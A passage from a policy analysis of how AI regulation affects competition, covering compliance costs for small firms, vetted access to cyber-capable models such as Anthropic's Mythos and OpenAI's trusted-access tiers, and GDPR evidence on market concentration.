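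The largest companies also influence what counts as good evidence. The EU's code of practice lets signatories show that they comply with the AI Act, and a task force of signatories helps apply the code consistently. In a study summarized in CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón argue that large providers are becoming "co-stewards" of the rules that govern them. The Commission says independent experts drafted the code with input from nearly 1,000 stakeholders, but a small developer can still end up following procedures that suit a company with a compliance department.

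### What would lower the startup's bill

The table applies four remedies to the startup from the earlier example, with invented savings.

| Remedy | Startup's first-year bill | Burden ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | €260,200 | 13.0% |
| Free templates halve the cost of documentation | €250,200 | 12.5% |
| Free public tests cut testing to €5,000 | €250,200 | 12.5% |
| A simpler quality system costs a third as much | €160,200 | 8.0% |
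| A common fund pays the auditor | €195,550 | 9.8% |
| All four | €75,550 | 3.8% |

Templates and public tests save little in this example, but they also cost regulators little to provide. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, has offered free software for running model evaluations since 2024. Developers can train their models to pass published tests, so regulators need to keep some questions secret. Shared facilities save more. Intellera estimated that public innovation hubs and testing centers would cut its small provider's costs from €301,200 to €229,444.

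A simpler quality system saves small companies the most, but their products can still harm many people. A company of ten people can sell software that sets drug doses for a million patients. It would be safer to base the duty on the number of people who could be harmed as well as on company size.

A common fund would charge every company the same share of its revenue and pay the auditors itself. If the two companies in the example shared their combined audit costs this way, the startup would owe about €350 and the large firm's share would rise by only 8%. The fund could also assign auditors and decide the order of audits, so big clients couldn't buy earlier audits. There is some evidence that such arrangements make audits more honest. In a 2013 experiment in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common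 pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the common pool contributed.

Mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's audit, helps companies that sell abroad. If the startup entered three countries that each required a €65,000 audit, recognition would save it €130,000. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States already accept a single audit of a medical device maker's quality system. PerceptIn would have benefited from something similar. Wu and Liu recalled in *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (2021) that each deployment took at least eight months after the technology was ready, and complained of filing repetitive paperwork with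 different offices. But companies may choose the most lenient country's auditors, so the countries have to inspect one another's auditors.

Regulatory sandboxes let companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. The AI Act makes them free for small firms in most cases and protects participants from fines if they follow the regulator's guidance in good faith. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in 2020 that companies in the UK financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15% more capital after they entered. AI companies may benefit less from theirs, because places are limited and the regulator chooses who gets one. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), national authorities now have until August 2, 2027 to open a sandbox. If they all use the full time, a startup would have four months in one before the high-risk duties begin.

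### Waiting until AI can do the paperwork

AI may remove much of the cost of compliance. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) proposes an "automatability trigger", which would keep a rule from taking effect until AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. Unlike a compute threshold, the trigger would cap the cost for every developer, and software companies could expect a market for compliance tools.

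Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, the weights of a model that makes it much easier for an amateur to engineer a pathogen. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train. Checking a model for this ability now takes human experts. The law would start a month after the Secretary of Commerce found an automated test that

- wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones,
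- costs no more than $10,000 per model,
- is available to every covered company on fair terms, and
- produces a summary that a person can easily check.

The error rates would be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, the government would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous without a single miss, and nobody has that many. The test would also raise false alarms. If it were run on 1,000 models and five were dangerous, it would correctly flag about five and wrongly flag about ten, whose developers would then need the expensive human experts after all.

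O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that some requirements can't be automated, such as guarding a data center, testing that depends on human ingenuity, and waiting periods set by law. They also warn that a dangerous ability could emerge before there is a tool to check for it, and that a few vendors could dominate the market for approved tools and charge high prices. An attacker could also use an automated test to train a more dangerous model. Marino and Lane add that checking information from suppliers the developer doesn't trust, such as the origin of purchased training data, is an unsolved problem.

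Automation could widen the relative gap in compliance costs between small and large firms even as it lowers costs for both. Suppose that AI cuts every cost in the earlier example by 80% except the outside audit. The startup's bill falls from €260,200 to about €104,000, or 5.2% of revenue, and the large firm's falls to 0.04%. As a share of revenue, the startup's bill rises from about 100 times the large firm's to nearly 140 times, because the audit makes up most of what the startup still pays. A common fund for audits would therefore become more useful as the paperwork got cheaper.

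A requirement that takes effect only when an automated test becomes available also needs a backup in case the test never arrives. A legislature could set a date after which the largest developers have to comply by hand, and let smaller ones wait for the test. For a danger as serious as an engineered pathogen, that date should be early, and the government should pay for testing any small developer's model that shows warning signs in the meantime.

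## Restricting powerful models to vetted users

Under vetted access, a developer checks its customers and gives its most dangerous models only to those who pass. Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have done this with models that are good at finding security flaws.

A model that finds software flaws for programmers to fix can also help criminals exploit them. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, points out that both tasks need the same reasoning. If a developer trains its model to refuse such requests, defenders lose the help too. Vetting lets defenders use the model first and repair their software before attackers get a model as good.

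### Promote, manage or deny

In 2025, policy researchers described three degrees of this approach, which they call differential access. With *promote access*, the developer encourages defenders to use a low-risk model and may let anyone download it. With *manage access*, the developer sorts users into tiers. The maker of a major operating system might get a nearly unrestricted model, a small security firm might get one that will confirm a flaw is real but won't plan an attack, and everyone else would get the ordinary safeguards. With *deny by default*, only a few organizations get the model at all.

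To choose between them, the developer rates the model's hacking skill from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to a well-funded state), on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute. The model's overall rating is its highest score in any area. The developer then rates each defender on how many others depend on it and how safely it can handle a dangerous tool.

The second rating disadvantages poor defenders. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are attractive targets, but many can't afford basic security tools, so they would wait longest for the model. The same researchers warned that this could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. A long wait is also dangerous if a hostile state steals the model or builds its own, because most defenders would face an attack without having used anything like it. The researchers recommended starting with defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers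 and security firms.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic took an approach close to deny by default on April 7, 2026, when it announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program that gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations.

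By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. It chose organizations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

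Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, the 200 organizations invited by June were one in a thousand of them. The company said it couldn't open the model to everyone because, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

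It has widened access in stages since then, apart from the weeks when a government order suspended it.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Anthropic's best model for security work |
|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations |
| June 2 | About 150 more, after security checks |
| June 9 | Everyone gets Fable 5, with safeguards that block much security work; Glasswing partners get Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
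| August 21 | Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code, but can't give it instructions directly |
| October 6 | Security professionals in general can apply for a Mythos model, including individuals |
| November 9 | Everyone gets Fable 5.2; approved applicants get Mythos 5.2 |

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again one model with different safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The restriction therefore makes very little difference to most users and mainly affects people who work in security or biology.

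### The antitrust objection

Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Glasswing might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. Members could secure their products months before their rivals could. If the model then became public, the rivals' products would be easier to attack, giving customers a reason to prefer the members' products. The group included CrowdStrike, a large security company, but not its smaller competitors. Singh also found it unclear how Anthropic had decided what counted as critical, since Meta and Oracle were not members.

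Another worry was that members would share technical information and that their "best practices" would become standards that newcomers had to meet. Singh wanted Anthropic to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would challenge a plan. The department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. A letter could limit how long the exclusivity lasted and bar members from using the model to improve their products in other ways.

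The legal case would depend heavily on whether the partners had agreed with Anthropic to keep others out, because US law generally lets a single company choose its customers. Singh cites no evidence of such an agreement. The browser market, one of Singh's examples, also turned out better than the argument predicts. Mozilla, a much smaller browser maker than Google, reported 271 flaws that Mythos had found in one version of Firefox (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*).

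The feared public release hasn't happened in the form Singh described either, because the public got a model that blocks the most dangerous requests. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April would have given Google's rivals the same access as Google, but it would also have given criminals that access while most software still had its old flaws.

Anthropic could still have admitted more defenders sooner, but vetting takes time. If a reviewer needs one working day per organization, checking 200,000 of them would take about 870 years of work, or almost nine years for a staff of 100. Faster, less careful checks would also be dangerous, because an attacker who breaks into one badly protected member could use the model through its account.

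That explains why the first group was small better than it explains who was in it. The economic part of Singh's argument holds despite the legal doubts, because a head start is worth money whether or not it is lawful. Asking for a review letter would have taken Anthropic little effort.

### The projects that were left out

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, complained that Glasswing had left out important projects. Anthropic considers whether an attack could affect 100 million people, which should favor widely used volunteer projects such as curl. But a volunteer project may have nobody to fill in the application or meet the security requirements.

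Anthropic answered in part that the Linux Foundation was a partner and that maintainers could apply through a separate program. Of the $4 million, it gave $2.5 million to open-source security groups through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Those credits go to organizations that help maintainers, beginning with a few large grants, so a small project depends on one of those organizations choosing it.

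Credits also pay for the wrong thing in many cases. Pesoli and colleagues split the cost of each genuine flaw that a project accepts and fixes into four parts:

cost per fix = (*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / (*N* × *s*)

*G* is the cost of generating reports with the model, *V* is the cost of checking them, *R* is the cost of preparing patches and tests, and *T* is the cost of reviewing and releasing the fixes. *N* is the number of reports, and *s* is the share that are genuine.

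In a hypothetical example, a scan costs $10,000 and produces 100 reports, half of them genuine. Checking each report takes two hours, and preparing and releasing each fix takes eight, all at $100 an hour. The total is $10,000 + $20,000 + $40,000 = $70,000, or $1,400 per fix. A free scan would lower that to $1,200. If the maintainers are volunteers, the remaining $60,000 represents 600 hours of unpaid work.

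The scan price is realistic. According to the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, Mythos Preview searched FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for roughly $10,000, and OpenBSD, an operating system, for under $20,000. The group also noted that fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found had been fixed at the time of the April announcement. AI can write patches too, but in one evaluation about 20% of the best system's patches were wrong despite passing every automated check, so somebody who knows the code has to read them. Volunteer projects often can't assign engineers to that work, as Apple can.

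Anthropic's first credits were worth 25 times its $4 million in cash donations. At $100 an hour, that cash would pay for 40,000 hours of work, or four hours for each of 10,000 flaws if all of them had been in open-source code. More credits for scanning would do little to relieve a shortage of reviewers like the one at curl.

### OpenAI's wider program

OpenAI began its own program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. From the start it verified individuals as well as organizations. In April, when Glasswing had about 50 members, OpenAI announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI promised objective criteria and wanted to automate the checks over time.

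Those larger numbers are for a weaker form of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows that most members got the ordinary model with fewer refusals, and a smaller set of partners got the specialized one. In August OpenAI renamed the two levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the ordinary model carried out 1.5% of advanced security requests, the same model under Blue 2.0%, and the specialized model under Red 95.0%. Blue helps a lot with everyday defense, such as reviewing code and responding to incidents, but only Red makes much difference for the hardest work.

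The two companies' access policies have also become more similar. According to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026), OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers when it came out in November. Anthropic, meanwhile, opened its program to individuals. The table compares their requirements. Anthropic's three tiers come from its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

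| Tier | Open to | Intended work | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organizations and individuals | Investigating attacks, confirming flaws | Identity or business check, two-step login |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized practice attacks | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of expertise |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organizations, up to 25 users | Testing systems such as power grids | Also centrally managed devices and a review with the US government |
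| OpenAI, Blue | Organizations and individuals | Most defensive work | Identity check, monitoring, signed declarations, and hardware security keys for individuals |
| OpenAI, Red | Organizations and individuals | Advanced research and authorized testing | The same, with a separate request |

A researcher working alone can apply for OpenAI's top tier but not for Anthropic's top two. From a testing firm, Anthropic accepts a single proof of standing, such as recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalog, which a good researcher can earn for free. A small firm without such a proof must be at least a year old, employ two testers with professional certificates and show recent client work. A new firm with one tester can therefore qualify only with a proof of standing.

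Identity checks exclude other people. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and it doesn't accept digital or temporary paper IDs. This shuts out researchers who need a pseudonym, as identity checks on bug-reporting platforms also do. Power companies outside the US that want Specialized Access must accept a review involving the US government.

Anthropic aims to answer Defense applicants in two days and Red Team applicants in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI seems to have been stricter about retries. In a thread on its forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a rejected applicant quoted a support reply that the program "does not support retries or appeals", although the website had told the applicant to retry. This is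 one person's account, but an automated check with no appeal will permanently exclude some honest people.

### Did exclusion hurt anyone?

Organizations behaved as if access was valuable. They spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), which described the two companies as a new center of power in the security industry. Security firms also advertise their acceptance into Anthropic's program. Elisity, which sells network security software, announced that it was the first company of its kind to publicize its place in it. If customers come to expect vendors to be in the program, firms outside it could lose sales even where the model would make no difference to their product.

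It is harder to tell whether outsiders ended up less secure. The 271 flaws Mozilla found with Mythos suggest that members gained a lot, since an earlier public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 in Firefox in two weeks. But Mozilla had also built software around Mythos to run tests, remove duplicates and track fixes, so the model doesn't account for the whole difference. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Most defenders need to find flaws first, so an excluded company with a good public model may have missed less than the publicity suggested.

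Nobody seems to have compared break-ins, fixes or sales at similar organizations inside and outside the programs. Small maintainers could be harmed even without an attack if well-funded members scan their code and send them more reports than they can read. O'Shei similarly argues that vetted access protects companies with large security budgets, while the open-source projects they depend on receive whatever the automated tools find.

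### Designing the vetting

A developer that vets its users most needs published criteria, because without them applicants can only lobby. In April, Anthropic had no criteria that an outsider could apply; its October rules list the evidence that each kind of applicant needs. But criminals can also read published criteria and set up a company that meets them. Monitoring what approved users do with the model catches some of these companies, and a requirement such as a year in business makes each one slower to replace.

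Small maintainers also need reserved places in the review queue. Suppose reviewers can handle 50 applications a week and receive 60 from large organizations and 10 from small projects. If they start with the applicants whose software reaches the most people and whose security is best, they may never get to the small projects. Reserving 10 places a week would let them review every small project's application, but would reduce decisions for large organizations from 50 to 40. Reviewers should judge maintainers by how many people use their software and help them meet the security requirements, for example by lending them hardware keys.

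Subsidies should cover people's time as well as access to the model. Access is getting cheaper. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than the prices Anthropic set for Mythos Preview. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to defenders of essential services, which covers training and technical support as well as subsidized access, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. A hospital with one overworked administrator will probably gain more from the support than from cheap tokens.

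Most small organizations don't need to use a restricted model themselves. A vetted security company can run the model and give its customers only the result, such as a suggested patch or an alert. The customers can't tell the model to write an attack, so nobody has to vet each of them. OpenAI started a program of this kind in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), and Anthropic followed in August. One approved vendor with 5,000 customers protects more defenders than Glasswing did.

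The vendors then also become gatekeepers. Anthropic requires separate approval for each product or service, and if large vendors were approved first, they would have a head start over small ones, much as Singh feared. A nonprofit scanning service open to any maintainer would be a useful alternative for software that nobody pays to protect.

The developer should also announce in advance when exclusivity will end. Glasswing's exclusive period lasted 182 days, from April 7 until Anthropic opened applications for a Mythos model in October, but outsiders didn't know in advance how long it would last. After the announced date, the developer could keep its checks in place to screen out attackers while giving access to any defender who meets the criteria. Six months seems a reasonable limit, since Anthropic expected competitors to catch up in 6 to 12 months. Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders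 shouldn't rely on a few providers and should also learn to work with open-weight models.

Finally, someone outside the company should be able to review refusals. The Internet Governance Project notes that in Glasswing, Anthropic found the flaws, coordinated their disclosure and decided who could use the model, while bug bounties spread that work among researchers, platforms and vendors. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. That body could start hearing appeals well before then. It could see the evidence behind each refusal in confidence, and publish how many small applicants each company turns away and why. It would need a short deadline for deciding appeals, because a defender who wins after six months has already missed the head start.

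## Measuring whether a safeguard entrenched incumbents

Nobody tracks how companies fare after most AI safeguards help or hinder them, and the same is true of Project Glasswing. If a market becomes more concentrated after a rule takes effect, the rule may be responsible, but large software firms often take market share from small ones anyway.

To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs an outcome, a comparison group and a baseline date. Market shares show whether the leaders gained, counts of new and closing firms show whether small firms gave up, and prices show whether the survivors could charge more. The comparison group is similar firms that the rule doesn't cover, whose results are the best available guess at what would have happened without it. Because firms prepare for a law before it takes effect, a baseline dated the week before may already include some of the damage.

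Regulators usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. The 2010 US merger guidelines called a market above 2,500 points highly concentrated, and the 2023 guidelines lowered that threshold to 1,800. In a hypothetical example, a new rule covers hiring software but not payroll software.

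| Market share | Hiring, before | Hiring, after | Payroll, before | Payroll, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest firm | 40% | 45% | 40% | 43% |
| Second | 25% | 27% | 25% | 26% |
| Third | 15% | 16% | 15% | 14% |
| Fourth | 10% | 12% | 10% | 9% |
| Fifth | 10% | closed | 10% | 8% |
| HHI | 2,650 | 3,154 | 2,650 | 2,866 |

The index rose by 504 points for hiring software and by 216 for payroll software. If it would have risen equally in both markets without the rule, the rule caused the 288-point difference. A regulator who looked only at hiring software would overstate the effect by 75%.

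Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It depends on the two markets having followed similar paths before the rule, so an investigator needs several earlier observations of both. The index also misses some kinds of harm. A start-up with 1% of the market adds only one point to the score, and the score doesn't change if every firm loses half its customers.

### Google's share after the GDPR

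Economists have used these methods extensively on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. The GDPR is a costly safeguard against the misuse of personal data, though it isn't an AI law. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to process personal data. Many must appoint a data protection officer, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue. The law also covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, so a clean comparison group is hard to find even outside the EU.

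In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. They scanned more than 27,000 popular sites 14 times between May 23 and December 3, 2018, while appearing to browse from France, and recorded which vendors each page contacted.

Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites tended to keep the largest ones, so the concentration index for all vendors rose from 146 to 171, or 17%. Google's share of all links between sites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

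The concentration index of 146 is low partly because it counts each Google product as a separate vendor. If Google counts as one company, its 28.8% share of the market contributed 829 points on its own, and that contribution later rose to 1,018. The increase of about 188 points is well above the 100 points that American regulators use as a warning sign in mergers. Google did lose customers, though. The share of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78.3% to 72.0%, so Google's market share grew while the market shrank.

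Most of the effect had faded by December. Sites used about as many vendors as before the law, and the overall index was within 1% of its old level. Advertising, which regulators had scrutinized most, was still 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, which may be why sites felt free to add vendors again. But vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the law, so it may still have been lower in December than it would have been without the law. Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the deadline and no clean comparison group, and they trust their short-run figures most.

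Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that Google gained share while most vendors lost it, according to a summary by Competition Policy International. Their data recorded what an American visitor would see, so they could detect the law's effect only where sites changed what they showed people outside the EU.

The index rose by 25 points both among sites that used a privacy pop-up tool and among those that didn't, so Google's gain did not come from consent pop-ups, which economists had expected to favor brands that users recognize. The websites themselves chose the large vendors, perhaps because those vendors had better products or seemed legally safer. A costly rule can therefore entrench a supplier because its customers are cautious, even if complying costs every supplier the same.

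### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when GDPR took effect. Roughly a third of all apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by 47%. The apps that left had only about 3% of total usage, as one would expect if compliance costs drove out apps that earned little. The fall in new apps may matter more, because the number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%.

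Janßen and colleagues also tried to build a comparison group. In the year after the law, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store. Among apps from six distant countries, including Japan, India and Russia, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. They concluded that the law had affected apps worldwide, but the same numbers would appear if something else had removed apps everywhere.

A reply from researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) suggested that Google's own cleanup of its app store might explain the loss of apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and it was also removing apps without a privacy policy. Its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, about two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store shrank by only about a tenth after the law, roughly as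 it had before.

Janßen and colleagues had dismissed Google's policy changes as too early or too late to matter, but the reply shows that they missed one. They also noted that apps requesting sensitive data left at about twice the rate of others, but a purge aimed partly at privacy violations could also explain that. Their claim that the law drove out a third of the apps is therefore doubtful.

The evidence on new apps is stronger. The number of new arrivals fell by about half in both Google's and Apple's stores, and Google's cleanup of its own store can't explain the drop in Apple's. The decline began before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, either because developers were preparing for the law or because enthusiasm for making apps was already fading. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers and found that one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs,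 and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

### What the law cost firms of different sizes

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has the best comparison group. It uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company to compare firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms that operated only in the United States. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data than the American ones and used 15% less computing. From these changes, the paper estimates that the law raised the cost of using data by 22% on average, and by 28% for software firms. Total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small part of them.

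The cost of data rose less for larger firms, which suggests entrenchment. But the comparison leaves out multinationals, so it can't show how much the largest companies gained. The cost estimate also excludes costs that don't grow with the amount of data, such as a data protection officer's salary, and these probably create the widest gap between large and small firms.

In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) examined profits at 276,638 firms outside the EU. They compared industries that sold a large share of their output to European consumers with industries that sold little there. They found no significant effect of EU privacy regulation on profits across all firms. Among technology firms with high exposure, profits fell by 2.1% while sales held steady, so the loss probably came from compliance costs. The effect was no longer statistically significant from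 2019 on.

The researchers also repeated the calculation with false start dates, which economists call a placebo test. Dates before 2017 showed no significant effect, which makes it less likely that an older trend produced the result. A 2017 start date did show a significant effect, probably because firms had started spending on compliance before the deadline.

Frey and Presidente's findings on small and large firms depend on how they measured size. When they sorted firms by sales, small and large ones did equally badly. When they sorted by number of employees, the estimated loss was about two percentage points larger for small firms. When they sorted by total assets, only small firms had a significant loss. They acknowledge that the sample contains too few small firms to settle the matter.

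An earlier draft of the same research reported much larger effects, and people may still quote it. Citi gave the draft's headline figure as an 8% fall in profits among companies that targeted the EU, and VoxEU reported that the loss among small technology firms was twice the average. The published version doesn't repeat the 8% figure.

In a later survey of the research, Johnson (2024) concludes that the law sped up exits, slowed entry and reduced venture funding for technology firms. The direction of these effects seems reliable, but their sizes are uncertain, and nobody has shown that large firms gained lasting market share outside advertising technology.

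### From a privacy law to AI safeguards

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems resemble the GDPR most closely. Both laws reach many ordinary companies, require records and procedures, cover foreign sellers and set fines as a share of worldwide turnover. A bank choosing hiring software may therefore do what the websites did and stay with the supplier that looks legally safest. If regulators rarely enforce the duties, the shift toward such suppliers may fade.

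Fines based on worldwide turnover may also drive foreign firms out of the EU. Johnson and colleagues found that sites with few European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. Both risked the same percentage of global revenue, but the sites with few European visitors had less European business to protect. A small American developer with 2% of its sales in the EU faces a similar choice and might leave, while a large one would have the lawyers it needs to stay.

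The GDPR is much less useful for predicting the effects of licensing, vetted access or rules for frontier developers. Those rules directly cover only a handful of firms, and the cost of training already keeps most others out of the market. The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, which many apps needed to sell advertising, so developers lost revenue as well as paying for compliance. Audits and safety reports don't take away a company's source of income, so I expect paperwork alone to reduce entry by less than the 47% seen in the Play Store.

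### Why mid-sized firms may pay the most

Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated how much of American employers' wage bills went to complying with regulation from 2002 to 2014, using records of the occupations employers hired and descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. The average share was 1.34%. It rose with workplace size, peaked at around 500 employees and then fell. Most exemptions for small companies instead assume that the burden of regulation shrinks steadily as firms grow.

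Many American laws exempt the smallest employers, and the largest can spread their fixed costs, which would make the burden heaviest for mid-sized firms. The estimate probably understates the burden on small firms, because it counts only employees and small firms often hire outside lawyers and consultants. It also combines all regulation, so a single rule with a high fixed cost and no exemption could still weigh most on the smallest firms.

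An exemption can leave mid-sized firms with the heaviest burden in the market. Suppose a rule costs €600,000 a year and exempts firms with fewer than 750 employees, and the average salary is €60,000. A firm with 800 employees has a wage bill of €48 million and pays 1.25% of it, while one with 80,000 pays about 0.01%. The rule would then do the most harm to the firms best placed to challenge the leader, and others would stay small to avoid it, as some American companies did under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A regulator that compares only "small" and "large" companies would miss the burden on mid-sized firms, so it should calculate burden ratios for at least four size bands.

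### What is known about AI laws so far

AI laws are too new for studies of their effect on competition like those done on the GDPR. California's SB 53 has applied for eleven months, the European Commission has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for four months, and the EU's duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. The evidence so far is mostly surveys, anecdotes and forecasts.

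In the best-known survey on entry, from 2022, the German organization appliedAI questioned 113 European AI start-ups, and about 16% said they were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU. They answered before lawmakers had finished the Act, and considering a move doesn't commit a firm to it. The survey of German app developers is more informative because they reported what they had actually done. Epoch AI's count of 12 developers with models above 10²⁵ FLOPs in mid-2025 could serve as a baseline. But more developers cross that threshold every year as computing gets cheaper, so a higher count in 2027 wouldn't show that the law was harmless to entry.

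*Models withheld from the EU.* Several large companies have delayed or withheld AI products in the EU. Google launched its chatbot Bard there months late in 2023, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Apple delayed its AI features there the same year, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. These cases had more to do with privacy and competition rules than with the AI Act. They may have helped European developers such as Mistral by removing a rival, though start-ups that wanted to build on the new Llama model lost that option. A small foreign developer that skips the EU doesn't make the news, so anecdotes can't show how common that is.

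Companies' published safety frameworks show who is complying with California's SB 53, and the state must publish anonymized summaries of incident reports starting in 2027. Neither source will show that a developer canceled a model, because a developer with no model has nothing to file.

*Forecasts.* Cost estimates for the AI Act, such as the 17% from Renda and colleagues, can't show who left the market.

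The 19 days in June 2026 when nobody could use Fable would be a better test than any of these because the start and end dates are exact. A service that passes its customers' requests on to models from many developers could check whether those customers moved to OpenAI and Google or to smaller developers, and how many returned to Fable in July. This would show who gains when the government takes a leading model off the market, but not the effect of a permanent approval process.

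### A monitoring plan

A regulator can measure entrenchment better if it plans the measurement before a rule starts. The AI Act's high-risk duties would suit this well, because a regulator that began in January 2027 would have eleven months to collect data before they apply. Public records go back further. The EU's database of high-risk systems can't supply the baseline, since companies don't have to register until the duties apply.

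| Indicator | Source | Sign of entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| New sellers each quarter | Company registers, public tenders, app marketplaces | Falls more than in the comparison group |
| Sellers that close or leave the EU | Company registers, regular scans of sellers' websites | Small and mid-sized sellers leave faster than large ones |
| HHI, with all of a parent company's products as one seller | Yearly survey of buyers such as employers and schools | Rises more than in the comparison group |
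| Burden ratio in each size band, including outside advisers | Short survey that pays sellers for their time | One band pays far more than the others |
| Waiting time for an outside audit | Auditors' records | Small sellers wait longer |
| Gap between American and EU launch dates | Companies' announcements | Grows, or more products never arrive |

The comparison group could be European companies that sell similar software outside the high-risk list, such as payroll tools. Sellers of AI built into products such as medical devices offer a second comparison, because their duties start eight months later. This comparison is weaker because those sellers will already be preparing to comply.

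The exemption for systems already on the market will distort the count of new sellers. Companies will probably rush to launch before December 2, 2027, and launches will then slump even if compliance is cheap. A regulator that compared 2026 with 2028 would blame the duties for that slump. Comparing the total for 2027 and 2028 with the total for 2025 and 2026 cancels out most of the distortion.

Small numbers of launches can also make the effect hard to measure. Suppose that new companies launched 200 hiring tools in the earlier period and 140 in the later one, while launches of payroll tools fell 10%, from 160 to 144. The regulator would have expected 180 new hiring tools, and the actual number is 22% lower. If launches are independent of one another, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. If the regulator pooled five kinds of high-risk software with similar numbers,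 chance would almost never produce it.

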